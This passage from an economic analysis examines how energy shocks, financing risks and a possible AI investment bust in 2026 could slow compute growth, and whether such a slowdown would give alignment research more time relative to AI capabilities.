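| Electricity | $1,314 | $3,942 |
| Total | $13,314 | $15,942 |
| Electricity's share | 10% | 25% |

Tripling the price of electricity raises the total cost of AI computing by about 20%. Chips offer roughly 30% more computing power per dollar each year, so about a year of normal progress would cancel the increase. The same price rise would close an aluminium smelter but not a data centre. Making a tonne of aluminium takes about 14,000 kilowatt-hours, so the rise would add $2,800 per tonne, roughly what a tonne sold for in 2025.

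An operator who has already bought the chips can pay even more for electricity. If customers pay just enough to cover the original cost of $13,314, the operator loses less by running the chip than by switching it off, as long as the electricity alone costs less than that. It reaches that level at about $1.01 per kilowatt-hour, ten times the starting price. Nobody would build a new data centre at such prices, but existing ones would keep running. The calculation assumes that customers' demand doesn't fall. If expensive energy also caused a recession, operators might have to cut their prices, and the break-even electricity price would fall too.

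Metals matter even less to the cost. A data centre might need 30 tonnes of copper per megawatt, which would cost $360,000 at $12,000 a tonne. The example implies a total cost of $40 million per megawatt, so doubling the copper price would add less than 1%.

Offering a high price for electricity doesn't help if nobody is allowed to accept it. In a physical shortage, a grid operator has to disconnect some users within minutes to prevent a wider blackout, and it chooses them by rules rather than price. A 2025 Texas law requires large new users of electricity, including data centres, to be ready for disconnection in such an emergency. Governments can also refuse new supply while leaving existing customers alone. Ireland's grid operator all but stopped approving new data centres around Dublin for several years from 2021, when data centres were taking a growing share of the country's electricity.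 A government whose voters have lost electricity may well go further, and local votes against data centres suggest that many people would approve.

AI companies' ability to pay therefore protects them well against high energy prices but poorly against rationing. It may even make rationing more likely, because politicians have a reason to intervene whenever AI companies outbid smelters or households.

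### The case for a long decline

The 2026 shock came from a war, and supply can recover when the war ends. The limits-to-growth argument is that the world faces a lasting energy scarcity. It begins with energy's role in the economy. Robert Ayres and Benjamin Warr measured "useful work", the part of the energy supply that does something people want, such as turning a wheel or heating a furnace. They found that economic output followed it closely through the twentieth century, with a correlation of about 0.9.

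Energy has a much smaller role in standard models. A common form is Y = A × Kᵃ × Lᵇ × Eᶜ, where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, E is energy and A is technology. Economists often set each exponent equal to that input's share of total costs, which for energy is usually between 5% and 10%. With c = 0.05, losing a tenth of the energy supply reduces output by only 0.5%. If energy matters as much as Ayres and Warr believe, c should be several times larger. With c = 0.5, the same loss reduces output by about 5%.

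A correlation can't show which exponent is right, because a growing economy also buys more energy. Still, Ayres and Warr have a point about cost shares, which show how much a small change in supply matters when people can adjust but can badly understate the effect of a large or sudden loss. Electricity is only a tenth of the cost of the AI chip in the example, but without electricity the chip can't run.

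The next part of the argument is that energy and metals are getting harder to extract. For energy, analysts measure this by energy return on investment (EROI), the energy a source delivers divided by the energy used to get it. The share left for the rest of society is 1 − 1/EROI. When EROI falls from 30 to 10, that share drops only from 97% to 90%, but a further fall to 2 would leave just 50%. Those who expect a decline say oil is heading towards the range where the share falls quickly, as producers turn from easy fields to deep water and fracking. They often add that solar and wind power have low returns once one counts the storage they need.

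Mining shows a similar trend. The average grade of Chilean copper ore, meaning the share of copper in it, fell by 28.8% in a decade. Copper ore now contains about 0.5% metal on average, so miners move 200 tonnes of ore for each tonne of copper. Between 2003 and 2013, Chile's copper mines increased their energy use by 46% and their output by 30%, so energy use per tonne rose by about 12%, or a little over 1% a year. This raises the cost of copper slowly, and cheaper energy or better machinery could offset it.

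In 2021, Simon Michaux of the Geological Survey of Finland made the most ambitious estimate of how much metal the world would need to replace its whole fossil-fuel system with electric vehicles, renewable power and batteries. He found that demand for several metals would far exceed known reserves. Much of that demand came from his assumption that grids would need batteries large enough to store about four weeks of wind and solar power.

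Carbon Tracker, a think tank that studies the energy transition, replied that he had overstated the need for batteries by assuming chemistries that manufacturers were already abandoning. Many new batteries contain no nickel or cobalt. Few planners expect batteries to cover whole weeks, since grids can also use hydropower, long-distance lines and spare gas plants. Reserves are also a poor measure of what exists, because they include only deposits that companies have found and can mine profitably at current prices. They tend to grow when prices rise.

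Carbon Tracker pointed out that the minerals for the energy transition weigh 300 times less than the fossil fuels they replace, but this counts only refined metal, not the rock mined to produce it. If all the metal came from ore as poor as today's copper ore, counting the rock would shrink the advantage from 300-fold to about 1.5-fold. Much of the metal comes from richer ore, though, and unlike fuel, it stays in use for decades and can be recycled.

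The best reply to the energy argument is that solar power and batteries both became roughly 90% cheaper between 2010 and the early 2020s. Their costs probably wouldn't have fallen so far if building them took ever more energy and scarce material. The IEA expects renewables to add 1,000 TWh each year to 2030, with more than 600 TWh of that coming from solar. It forecasts that world electricity demand will grow by about 1,050 TWh a year between 2025 and 2027, so new renewable output could cover nearly all the growth. Energy return on investment (EROI) also looks less threatening when analysts measure every source at the point of use. Paul Brockway and colleagues estimated in 2019 that fossil fuels return only about 6 units of energy per unit spent by the time they reach consumers, and about 3 when consumers receive them as electricity. The world has therefore been growing on much lower returns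 than those measured at the well.

These replies make an unavoidable fall in the world's energy supply look unlikely in the next few decades, but they do not guarantee an easy transition. Fossil fuels still provide about 80% of primary energy, and many ships, mines and chemical plants have no cheap electric alternative yet. A few countries control much of the refining and manufacturing that the transition depends on. The critics are right that growing demand for copper, transformers and grid connections could make energy more expensive and slow projects for years. These problems are much stronger evidence for energy scarcity in particular places and periods than for a permanent decline of the whole world economy.

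### What 2026 did not test

A long decline may be unlikely, but the experience of 2026 can't rule it out, because most of what protected AI was temporary or came from unaffected regions. Inventories covered part of the missing oil, but Xinhua reports that the IMF has warned they are falling towards levels that could trigger sharp price jumps. Gulf Industry quotes the IMF's head, Kristalina Georgieva, as saying that "the energy shock is not over" and reports her saying that countries will have to refill their reserves. Other producers could pump more oil because the shortage started in one region, but a worldwide decline would leave no unaffected region to increase supply.

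The helium caverns have a similar limit. If they had held exactly a year of the chip industry's use when the war began, equal to a quarter of a year's world supply, replacing the whole missing 30% would have emptied them in 0.25 ÷ 0.30 years, or ten months. They actually held more, American exports rose, and some Qatari production resumed in the second half of 2026. But Qatar has said that Ras Laffan will need at least three years to recover fully, and demand for chips keeps growing, so chipmakers may yet have to rely on outbidding other users more than they did in the first months.

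A slow decline would also give people more time to adapt than a war would. Factories could install better recycling, and data-centre operators could build their own solar plants and batteries. The greater danger to AI labs would probably be losing money from customers and investors. A lab can afford electricity at three times the price only while somebody is willing to pay for its models. If years of expensive energy left households and businesses poorer, the lab could lose that income long before its data centres ran short of power.

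## How a recession or an investment bust reaches AI companies

AI companies draw on four main sources of money: the cash that large technology firms earn from their older businesses, borrowing by specialist data-centre companies, sales of shares in the labs, and the state investment funds of the Gulf. A recession, a rise in interest rates and a loss of investor confidence affect each source differently.

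### Who pays for AI

Large technology firms spend the most on AI. The 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's lab xAI, add up to as much as $828 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). Much of the money comes from advertising, online shopping and business software. A recession reduces that income, since companies tend to cut advertising early, but the damage can be mild. Google's revenue still grew by about 9% in 2009.

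Interest rates used to matter little to these firms because they had more cash than they could spend. But in the third quarter of 2026, all of the five except Microsoft spent more on buildings and equipment than their operations brought in. *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* (Georgieva, 2026) reports that hyperscalers (the largest data-centre operators) now issue 10% of all investment-grade bonds (bonds that rating agencies consider fairly safe), up from less than 1% two years ago. If investors lost confidence in AI, most of these firms could cut their building programmes and go back to making large profits. They would therefore probably survive a bust, but AI could lose its biggest source of money very quickly.

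Specialist data-centre companies, or neoclouds, have no older business to fall back on. CoreWeave, one of the largest, borrows to buy chips and rents them to labs and technology firms. If such a company built a one-gigawatt site for $40 billion, the figure implied by the earlier electricity example, and borrowed $30 billion of it, it would pay $2.4 billion a year in interest at 8% and $3.6 billion at 12%. The extra $1.2 billion is more than the site's annual electricity bill of about $0.9 billion, so a rise in interest rates can cost a neocloud more than a doubling of electricity prices.

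A neocloud can also fail while its data centres are full if a large loan falls due and no lender will refinance it. Some potential lenders are under strain. Private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies, grew quickly in recent years, but in spring 2026 several of the biggest limited withdrawals as investors worried about bad loans, according to The New Arab's *IMF warns Middle East war driving financial stability risks*.

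The labs rely on selling shares because they spend far more than their sales bring in. Unlike loans, shares carry no interest and never have to be repaid, but their price depends heavily on the profits investors expect many years from now. An investor who wants 8% a year will pay $46 today for $100 of profit in ten years, while one who wants 12% will pay only $32. When interest rates rise or confidence falls, a lab must therefore sell a larger stake to raise the same amount, and any donation tied to its shares loses value. A recession alone might do less harm if customers keep paying for AI to save money.

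Part of the labs' funding comes from their own suppliers. OpenAI, for example, is due to receive a $30 billion investment from Nvidia, as well as $105 billion for a data centre (Landymore 2026, *IMF Warns That AI Bubble Could Take Down the Entire World Economy*). Much of that money will return to Nvidia when OpenAI buys chips. The IMF reviewed 14 such circular deals made since 2023, which combined about $300 billion of share purchases with $650 billion of borrowing (Vamvakidis and Wu 2026, *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*). In return, the companies that got the money promised $1.4 trillion of future revenue. If a lab in one of these deals can't meet its commitments, its supplier loses both a customer and part of an investment, and the lenders may not be repaid.

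Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI, and Qatar's state fund in Anthropic. Gulf funds like these are more patient investors that can wait many years for a return, and in a bust they might buy what others are selling. But their governments depend on oil and gas revenue, so an ordinary recession, which lowers the oil price, leaves the funds less to invest. Energy scarcity usually raises the price and leaves them more, but in 2026 the closure of the Strait of Hormuz kept some Gulf producers from selling at the high price. Those producers' economies are shrinking, and their governments may need the money at home.

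### Falling shares and rising sales in late 2026

Financing had become harder by the autumn. 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal report, says that in mid-October worries about borrowing costs and the labs' profitability pulled down chip shares and the bonds of companies such as CoreWeave. When a company's bonds lose value, it has to offer a higher return on new ones. Two Australian data-centre companies also postponed their stock-market listings.

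On 30 October the companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because investors feared that the big firms were spending too much. Shares fell more steeply on 5 November, two days after American voters backed candidates and ballot measures that sought to restrict data centres. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that by midday the technology-heavy Nasdaq index had fallen 5.2% and Nvidia 8%. CoreWeave was heading for a two-day loss of 18%. Three days later, Krugman (2026) noted in *After the Bubble Bursts* that hyperscalers' shares were 27% below their peak and that insurance against default on AI companies' bonds had become much more expensive.

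The fall on 5 November is better evidence of whether companies can build in the United States than of whether customers want AI. According to Oreskovic, Dan Ives, a usually optimistic analyst, responded by moving his forecast for the peak in spending growth from 2028 or 2029 to 2027. Ives expected at least 10% of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centres planned in the United States to be dropped, and up to 20% to face much longer approvals. He was forecasting slower growth in spending, which is far from a bust, and still expected the big firms to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027.

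Companies and investors were also still putting money into AI. Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion on 17 November, double the figure of a year earlier, according to Xinhua, and Anthropic completed a successful share sale. The share sale is the better evidence of confidence. Nvidia's revenue comes mostly from other companies' spending on AI, so it shows that the boom was continuing but not that it will pay for itself.

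### From an AI bust to a recession

If an AI bust happens while the economy is growing, investors would stop funding labs and data centres, but ordinary businesses would keep buying AI services. In a general recession, those businesses would cut their budgets and technology firms would earn less from advertising, though investors who still believe in AI may keep funding it. A company with paying customers and little debt might survive either. A bust that causes a recession would be worst for AI companies, because they would lose investors and customers at the same time.

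Economists disagree about how likely a burst AI bubble is to cause a recession. Krugman thinks it "will almost surely cause a recession", probably a worse one than the slump after the 1990s technology boom. Menzie Chinn is less sure in Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026). He points out that the United States imports much of its AI equipment. If a firm cancels a $1 billion order for foreign chips, American investment and imports both fall by $1 billion, so measured output hardly changes.

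Chinn then considers consumers, using an estimate that Americans spend about 2.7 cents less for each dollar of share wealth they lose. He takes a fall of $3 trillion as a benchmark, which would reduce spending by $81 billion. That is about 0.4% of the roughly $22 trillion that American consumers spend a year. Their spending had been growing by 2.5%, so growth would slow but stay positive.

A larger fall in share prices could cancel a whole year's growth. Gita Gopinath, a former chief economist of the IMF, estimated that a crash on the scale of 2000 would cost American households more than $20 trillion, as Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* reports. At 2.7 cents per dollar of lost wealth, spending would drop by $540 billion, or about 2.5%. Much of the disagreement between Chinn and Krugman may therefore be about how far shares would fall. The same percentage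 fall would destroy far more wealth now than in 2001, because the American stock market was worth 226% of the country's yearly output in early 2026, compared with 132% in 2001, according to the IMF's *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom* (2026).

Debt is the main difference between the crashes of 2000 and 2008. In 2000 most of the losses fell on shareholders, who were not left in debt, and the recession of 2001 lasted eight months. Before 2008, banks and households had borrowed heavily against houses. When house prices fell, banks lost so much that they stopped lending to sound businesses as well, and that recession lasted 18 months. Even after the milder crash, American employment took about four years to regain its earlier peak. Krugman expects a similarly slow recovery from an AI bust.

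The AI boom at first looked more like the one that ended in 2000, but it has moved towards the pattern of 2008. In October 2025 the IMF's chief economist at the time thought a bust was possible but a systemic crisis unlikely, according to BusinessWorld's *AI investment boom may lead to bust, but not likely systemic crisis*. In April 2026 the IMF still judged that a slowdown in AI investment would have a modest effect on financial stability. By October 2026, Vamvakidis and Wu named an AI-driven market correction as one of three rising risks and warned about borrowing by both the companies and the people who buy their shares. In the IMF's latest test of how banks would cope with a severe shock, banks holding 22% of the world's banking assets ended up with too little capital, up from 18% a year earlier.

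Losses would also spread through trade. South Korea's exports in September were more than 80% higher than a year before, largely because of AI, so a bust would hit Korean factories early. 凤凰网 reports that in the worst of three scenarios the IMF published in October, AI companies earn far less than investors expect, American investment and Asian exports fall, and world growth in 2028 is up to 1.3 percentage points lower. If growth would otherwise match the 3.4% forecast for 2027, it could fall to about 2.1%, close to a global recession. The IMF says the scenario isn't a forecast, but *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that its central forecast does assume the AI boom will moderate.

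Governments would be less able to help than in 2008. Many already have large debts, and the energy shock has raised inflation, which makes it risky for central banks to cut interest rates. The day after the November fall, Georgieva told central banks to allow for an AI-led slowdown while they fight inflation, according to EconoTimes' *IMF Chief Says Central Banks Must Weigh an AI Growth Slowdown*. The wider economy would probably keep growing through a small AI bust, but a large one after another year or two of borrowing could well cause a recession.

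### Why compute keeps growing after spending falls

Data-centre operators order chips long before they switch them on. In a hypothetical example, operators run 100 units of compute and have ordered another 80 for delivery over the next year. When investors lose confidence, the operators cancel a quarter of the outstanding orders and cut new orders, which take a year to arrive, from 80 units a year to 20.

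| After the bust | New chips delivered | Old chips retired | Installed base | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 60 | 5 | 155 | 55% |
| Year 2 | 20 | 10 | 165 | 6% |
| Year 3 | 20 | 20 | 165 | 0% |

In a severe bust, compute still grows by more than half in the first year and nearly stops growing in the second. Anyone tracking the number of working chips would therefore notice the bust about a year late. Capital spending in company accounts can also lag, since firms often pay when equipment arrives, so cancelled orders are an earlier sign.

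Operators finish many projects they regret starting. Suppose a company has spent $25 billion on a $40 billion site, and the finished site would now be worth only $20 billion. Stopping would lose the whole $25 billion unless the company could resell some of the equipment. Finishing would cost another $15 billion but reduce the loss to $20 billion. A company can abandon a site with only foundations at little cost if its chip orders allow cancellation, because chips are the largest cost and arrive late. The delay is therefore longest for projects near completion.

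A bust could also reduce the supply of chips years later. If chipmakers respond by cancelling new factories, they will have less capacity when demand returns, and investment can recover much faster than chipmakers can build factories.

A downturn may affect an individual lab very differently from the world as a whole. Labs mostly rent their compute, so one that runs out of money can lose it within weeks, while another customer uses the same chips. A lab with a long contract may instead owe billions of dollars for compute that its customers no longer want.

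### What happens to a bankrupt data centre

When a data-centre company goes bankrupt, the machines usually keep running. A court can stop creditors from collecting while the company renegotiates its debts, or lenders can take over the site and sell it. Either way, somebody will want to run the chips as long as customers pay more than the cost of electricity and staff.

The earlier electricity example gives a rough idea of the price. A chip, with its share of the equipment and building, cost $60,000 and had to earn $13,314 a year to cover its costs. Suppose the rent falls by half after two years, to $6,657. Electricity costs $1,314, which leaves $5,343 a year for the remaining three years. A buyer who wants a 15% return would pay about $12,200, or 20 cents for each dollar of the original cost. The first owner may still owe its lenders more than that. Newer chips would push the rent down further,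 so the real price could be lower.

Telecommunications companies went through an investment bust after 2000. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network of fibre-optic cables, listed assets of more than $22 billion when it went bankrupt in 2002. A company owned by Singapore's state investment fund later bought 61.5% of it for $250 million. The cables remained and carried cheap internet traffic for many years.

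AI chips will not keep their value for long. Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* reports that AI data centres are expected to last perhaps three to five years. In the same article, Shane Greenstein of Harvard Business School argues that their chips suit few other tasks and that many sites are too far from users to respond quickly. Distance matters less for AI than for other computing. One reader replied that a signal takes less than a tenth of a second to cross the United States and return, while a chatbot may need half a second to start answering. A remote site built for training could therefore serve most users of a finished model, if enough of them are willing to pay.

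The likeliest buyers of chips and data centres in a bust are companies that still have cash. Transformer suggests that a wealthy AI company could buy compute at a small fraction of its original price and speed up its own research. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University doubts cheap chips would help newcomers much, since the technology giants could still afford the latest hardware. These views are compatible, because the companies best able to buy at low prices are often the giants themselves. Lenders, foreign funds and governments might also bid, and some people already propose public ownership of data centres. Such sales would make it harder to track who holds powerful chips.

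The power supply may outlast the rest of a data centre. American utilities planned to invest $1.4 trillion between 2025 and 2030, partly to serve data centres. If a data centre closes, other customers can use its long-distance power lines, but they may also have to pay for local equipment that nobody needs. Some states now make data centres pay exit fees to prevent this.

### Whether a bust is likely

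The case for a bust is that AI companies need a huge income to justify what they are building. If the industry invests $1 trillion every year in equipment that lasts five years, it must eventually earn $1 trillion a year just to replace what wears out, before paying for electricity, staff or interest. Buildings last longer than chips, which lowers the figure somewhat. According to Transformer, the investor Harris Kupperman estimated in 2025 that the industry would need at least $320 billion a year to break even on that year's spending alone. Spending is still growing, and the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh expects the United States to spend more than $10 trillion on data centres and related infrastructure over the seven years to 2032, a larger share of output than railways, the electricity grid or the internet took.

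AI could also be as useful as its supporters think and still ruin its investors, as railways ruined many investors in Britain in the 1840s. Competition may pass most of the benefit on to customers. The benefits may also arrive too late for companies with loans to repay. Georgieva thinks people expect too much from AI in the short run and too little in the long run.

Those who doubt that a bust is coming point to sales. Customers want more computing than the big firms can supply, and AI systems now do valuable work, including much of the programming at the leading labs. An executive at Moody's has pointed out that the biggest spenders entered the boom with plenty of cash. The IMF estimates that shares are less overvalued than they were before the crash of the early 2000s, because today's companies have stronger earnings, according to The Nightly's *AI bubble or boom on the radar for economists*.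 In 2025 Kupperman put his target at many times the industry's revenue, but another year of rapid growth has made it look less remote.

A sharp fall in AI spending in the next several years seems quite likely, since earlier investment booms of this size mostly ended in one. Nobody has a good way to predict when, though some evidence would help. Sales to customers outside the AI industry are a better sign of demand than sales between AI companies, which circular deals can inflate. Rental prices for three-year-old chips would show whether customers want all the available compute or only the newest. If those prices collapsed while operators were still adding chips, there would probably be a glut.

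Before the telecommunications bust, companies laid cables in the late 1990s in the belief that internet traffic was growing tenfold every year. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko looked at the evidence at the time and found that traffic was only doubling each year. A similarly simple and useful check for AI would compare growth in what customers pay to use it with growth in the number of chips.

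## Whether slower growth would give alignment research more time

If an AI investment bust or a chip shortage slowed the growth of compute, AI systems would probably improve more slowly. Some people who worry about AI find this hopeful, because alignment research may finish first if it doesn't slow down too.

Suppose a dangerously capable system is four years away and a working alignment method is six years away, so the method comes two years too late. If slower growth halves the speed of capabilities research alone, the dangerous system is eight years away and the method comes two years before it. But if slower growth also halves the speed of alignment research, the method takes twelve years and comes four years too late. In this example, when capabilities research runs at half speed, alignment research has to keep more than three-quarters of its speed to finish first.

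Capabilities research and alignment research both use compute, money, skilled people and recent models, but in different proportions. Improving capabilities takes enormous training runs and even more compute for experiments. Alignment research is much smaller. Its scarcest inputs are skilled people and access to the newest models, which it needs because a method that works on an old model may fail on a more capable one. A shortage of chips should therefore slow capabilities research more than alignment research, but an economic contraction in which alignment researchers lose their jobs could slow alignment research more.

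### How task length depends on compute

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures capability by the length of the tasks an AI can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR first times skilled people on most of the tasks, which are mainly in software. An AI's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. The AI usually finishes faster than a person would.

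Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how this measure should respond if compute grew more slowly. Their starting equation is Y = F(A × C), where Y is task length, C is training compute and A is a multiplier for the quality of a lab's algorithms. Doubling A has the same effect as doubling C, because a lab with methods twice as efficient needs half the compute to reach the same task length.

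Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. In the model, the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β, where E is the compute a lab spends on experiments. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve. If E grows steadily, A's growth rate settles at λ/β times E's. If A grew faster than that, A^β would outgrow E^λ and A's growth would slow, and the opposite would happen if A grew more slowly.

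The model also relies on the historical record. Between 2019 and 2025, compute and task length both grew at steady exponential rates. Given the two equations, this is possible only if each 1% of extra training compute always lengthened tasks by the same percentage, γ. If labs also keep dividing their compute between training and experiments in the same way, it follows that

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute.

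Halving the exponential growth rate of compute therefore halves that of task length, so both take twice as long to double. A fall in compute growth from fourfold to twofold a year is a halving in this sense, because compute then doubles every twelve months instead of every six.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.454 and use about 0.95 for λ/β, so task length grows at 0.454 × (1 + 0.95) = 0.89 times the rate of compute. The table applies this to an AI that starts with 16-hour tasks and must reach 167-hour tasks, a working month. The last row is for flat spending. Nesov (2025) estimates in *Slowdown After 2028* that when funding stops rising, the compute of the largest training systems will grow about 1.4-fold a year, as chips get cheaper, instead of 3.55-fold.

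| Compute growth per year | Task-length growth per year | Doubling time | From 16-hour to month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3.4-fold | 6.8 months | 1.9 years |
| 2-fold | 1.8-fold | 13.6 months | 3.8 years |
| 1.4-fold | 1.3-fold | 28 months | 7.9 years |

To test part of the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared AI models of different sizes within two open families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in one family share the same methods (A) but differ in compute (C). On logarithmic scales, task length should rise with compute in a straight line, with the same slope for both families. When the families were allowed different starting levels, a single slope explained 91% of the variation across 30 data points. Adjusting for how efficiently the developers had used their compute raised this to 95%.

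This support is limited because the Qwen task lengths were converted from other benchmarks and the gains levelled off somewhat at the top. Comparing finished AI systems also can't show whether more experimental compute produces better algorithms, which is the part of the theoretical model that matters most in a slowdown.

The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. In this forecast, AI that completes month-long tasks with 80% reliability arrives seven years later than the past trend implies. At 50% reliability, the delay is four years, from 2029 to 2033. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after growth slows. If the gains from compute level off, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability increases from two years to seven.

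The forecast excludes, by design, a software-only singularity, in which better AI finds better algorithms, which produce still better AI, without more chips. The model treats compute as the only limit on algorithmic progress, so adding human or AI researchers has no effect on it.

### When a slowdown would start

Compute growth may slow even if the economy doesn't contract. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold rise in a lab's stock of compute adds about a year of lead time, the wait between planning a project and releasing the model. A lab can rent a few thousand chips almost at once. Buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, and building a data centre takes one to two years. At around $300 billion of compute, a lab would need new chip factories, which take four to five years to build. Investors who are unsure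 of the returns prefer to expand in stages and check the results of each, so longer lead times slow the whole expansion. If the 2025 trend continued, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

Builders can shorten the waits if they hurry. xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, and Epoch AI accepts that a tenfold rise might add only about four months.

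After a bust, progress in capabilities would slow later than spending. The installed base of chips would keep growing for about a year as existing orders arrived, and algorithms would keep improving for longer. One commenter on Nesov's post guessed that if labs stopped adding compute and staff, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve. The equation for A also implies that this rate would decline gradually if E stood still. Whitfill and colleagues put algorithmic progress at roughly 3.5-fold a year. If that rate took two and a half years to halve, algorithms would improve about ninefold in that time, compared with 23-fold if the rate did not fall.

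A recession or bust lasting a year or two could end before capabilities had slowed much, but alignment researchers could lose their jobs in the first months. Only a longer contraction would give alignment research much extra time.

### The forecasts against 2026

Spending has not slowed yet. In November 2026, Epoch AI found that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, up from about 2.2-fold at OpenAI when Epoch AI made its lead-time estimate. The estimate may still prove right, because the longest waits apply to larger projects than any the labs have finished so far.

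Task length has grown faster than compute can explain. In January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, expected the best model to reach a task length of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, up from five for a model released ten weeks earlier (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis, calculates that task length was growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. With a multiplier of 0.89, compute would have to grow more than 13-fold a year to explain this, several times faster than it is growing at any leading lab. The analysis predicts slower progress once reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, takes up a sizable share of compute. If so, part of the recent surge in task length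 was a one-off gain.

The measurements have become less reliable. Time horizon estimates for Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours, and METR calls figures above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. In November, it added much longer and more open-ended tasks for *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

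Outsiders who reanalysed METR's earlier data trust the growth rate more than the task lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under different assumptions, while a plausible error in the human completion times could change the task lengths by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) adds that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, so steady growth in task length need not mean steady growth in ability.

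The Whitfill model needs only the growth rate, but the date of a dangerous system also depends on what AI can do now. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. At the pace in the table's first row, a 33-fold gap amounts to almost three years of progress. Alignment researchers may therefore have more time than the METR trend suggests, with or without a contraction.

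AI prices have also fallen much faster than better chips alone would allow. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) finds that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has dropped 13-fold a year. If that continued through a bust, existing abilities would keep spreading even while new ones arrived more slowly. It would also help safety researchers, since half of last year's budget would buy 6.5 times as much work from a model of last year's standard. But the price trend partly depends on growth, because developers often train small, cheap models on the output of large, expensive ones.

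### When AI does the research

The most important development since the Whitfill model appeared is that AI does a growing share of AI research. The main estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on eleven weeks of work inside the company, is that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could easily be 1.3 or 3 times. METR credits AI with perhaps 80% of the acceleration, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4-fold.

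To double the pace of progress, AI must make researchers much more than twice as fast, because they still have to wait for experiments. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that each researcher may now do ten days' work in one day. Anthropic staff informally put the figure at about twelve.

Whitfill and colleagues also tried a second version of their model, in which human staff and compute both contribute to algorithmic progress. In this version, halving compute growth cuts the growth of task length by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because OpenAI's staff grew only 1.6-fold a year. AI labour can grow much faster. By the same formula, research labour growing nearly sevenfold a year would fully offset a fall in compute growth from fourfold to twofold. AI may have added that much labour in the past year, but it would have to do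 so every year, and the formula assumes that research labour can make up for a lack of experiments.

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) doubts that a lab could speed up progress for long by multiplying its researchers many times over without adding chips, because they would have more ideas than they could test. Erdil still gave about a 10% chance that, within a decade, progress would accelerate tenfold for at least a few months without much more compute. The evidence from Anthropic makes such an acceleration look more likely than that. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads METR's report as showing no bottlenecks so far, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of them.

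An economic bust that halved compute growth might slow capabilities progress by much less than half, because automated AI researchers run on chips that labs already have, and better algorithms let a lab run more of them on each chip. Energy rationing would slow progress more reliably, since it would stop the automated researchers along with their experiments.

### The plan to automate alignment research

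Several labs hope that AI can speed up alignment research too. Copies of a model would propose training methods, run experiments and look for flaws in other models, while people checked the results. OpenAI adopted such a plan in 2023, when it promised a new team a fifth of the compute the company had secured by then and aimed to solve the main technical problems in four years. It disbanded the team in May 2024. AI investment was booming, but Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, said when he left that it had sometimes struggled to get compute.

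The plan assumes growth, because AI has to become a good alignment researcher before it becomes too dangerous to trust with the job. It is not yet good enough. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Alignment research needs a lot of this kind of judgement, whereas much capabilities research aims at scores that a computer can check. For now, AI probably speeds up capabilities research more than alignment research.

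A slowdown could still help alignment research, even though it would delay both dangerous AI and the AI systems capable of doing that research. For example, an alignment problem might need 12 years of work at today's pace. In a boom, AI systems capable of alignment research arrive in year 3 and raise the pace tenfold, and a dangerous system arrives in year 4. If capabilities progress at half speed, these dates move to years 6 and 8, which doubles the time available before the dangerous system arrives.

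| Hypothetical case | AI researchers arrive | Dangerous system arrives | Work done by then, in years at today's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
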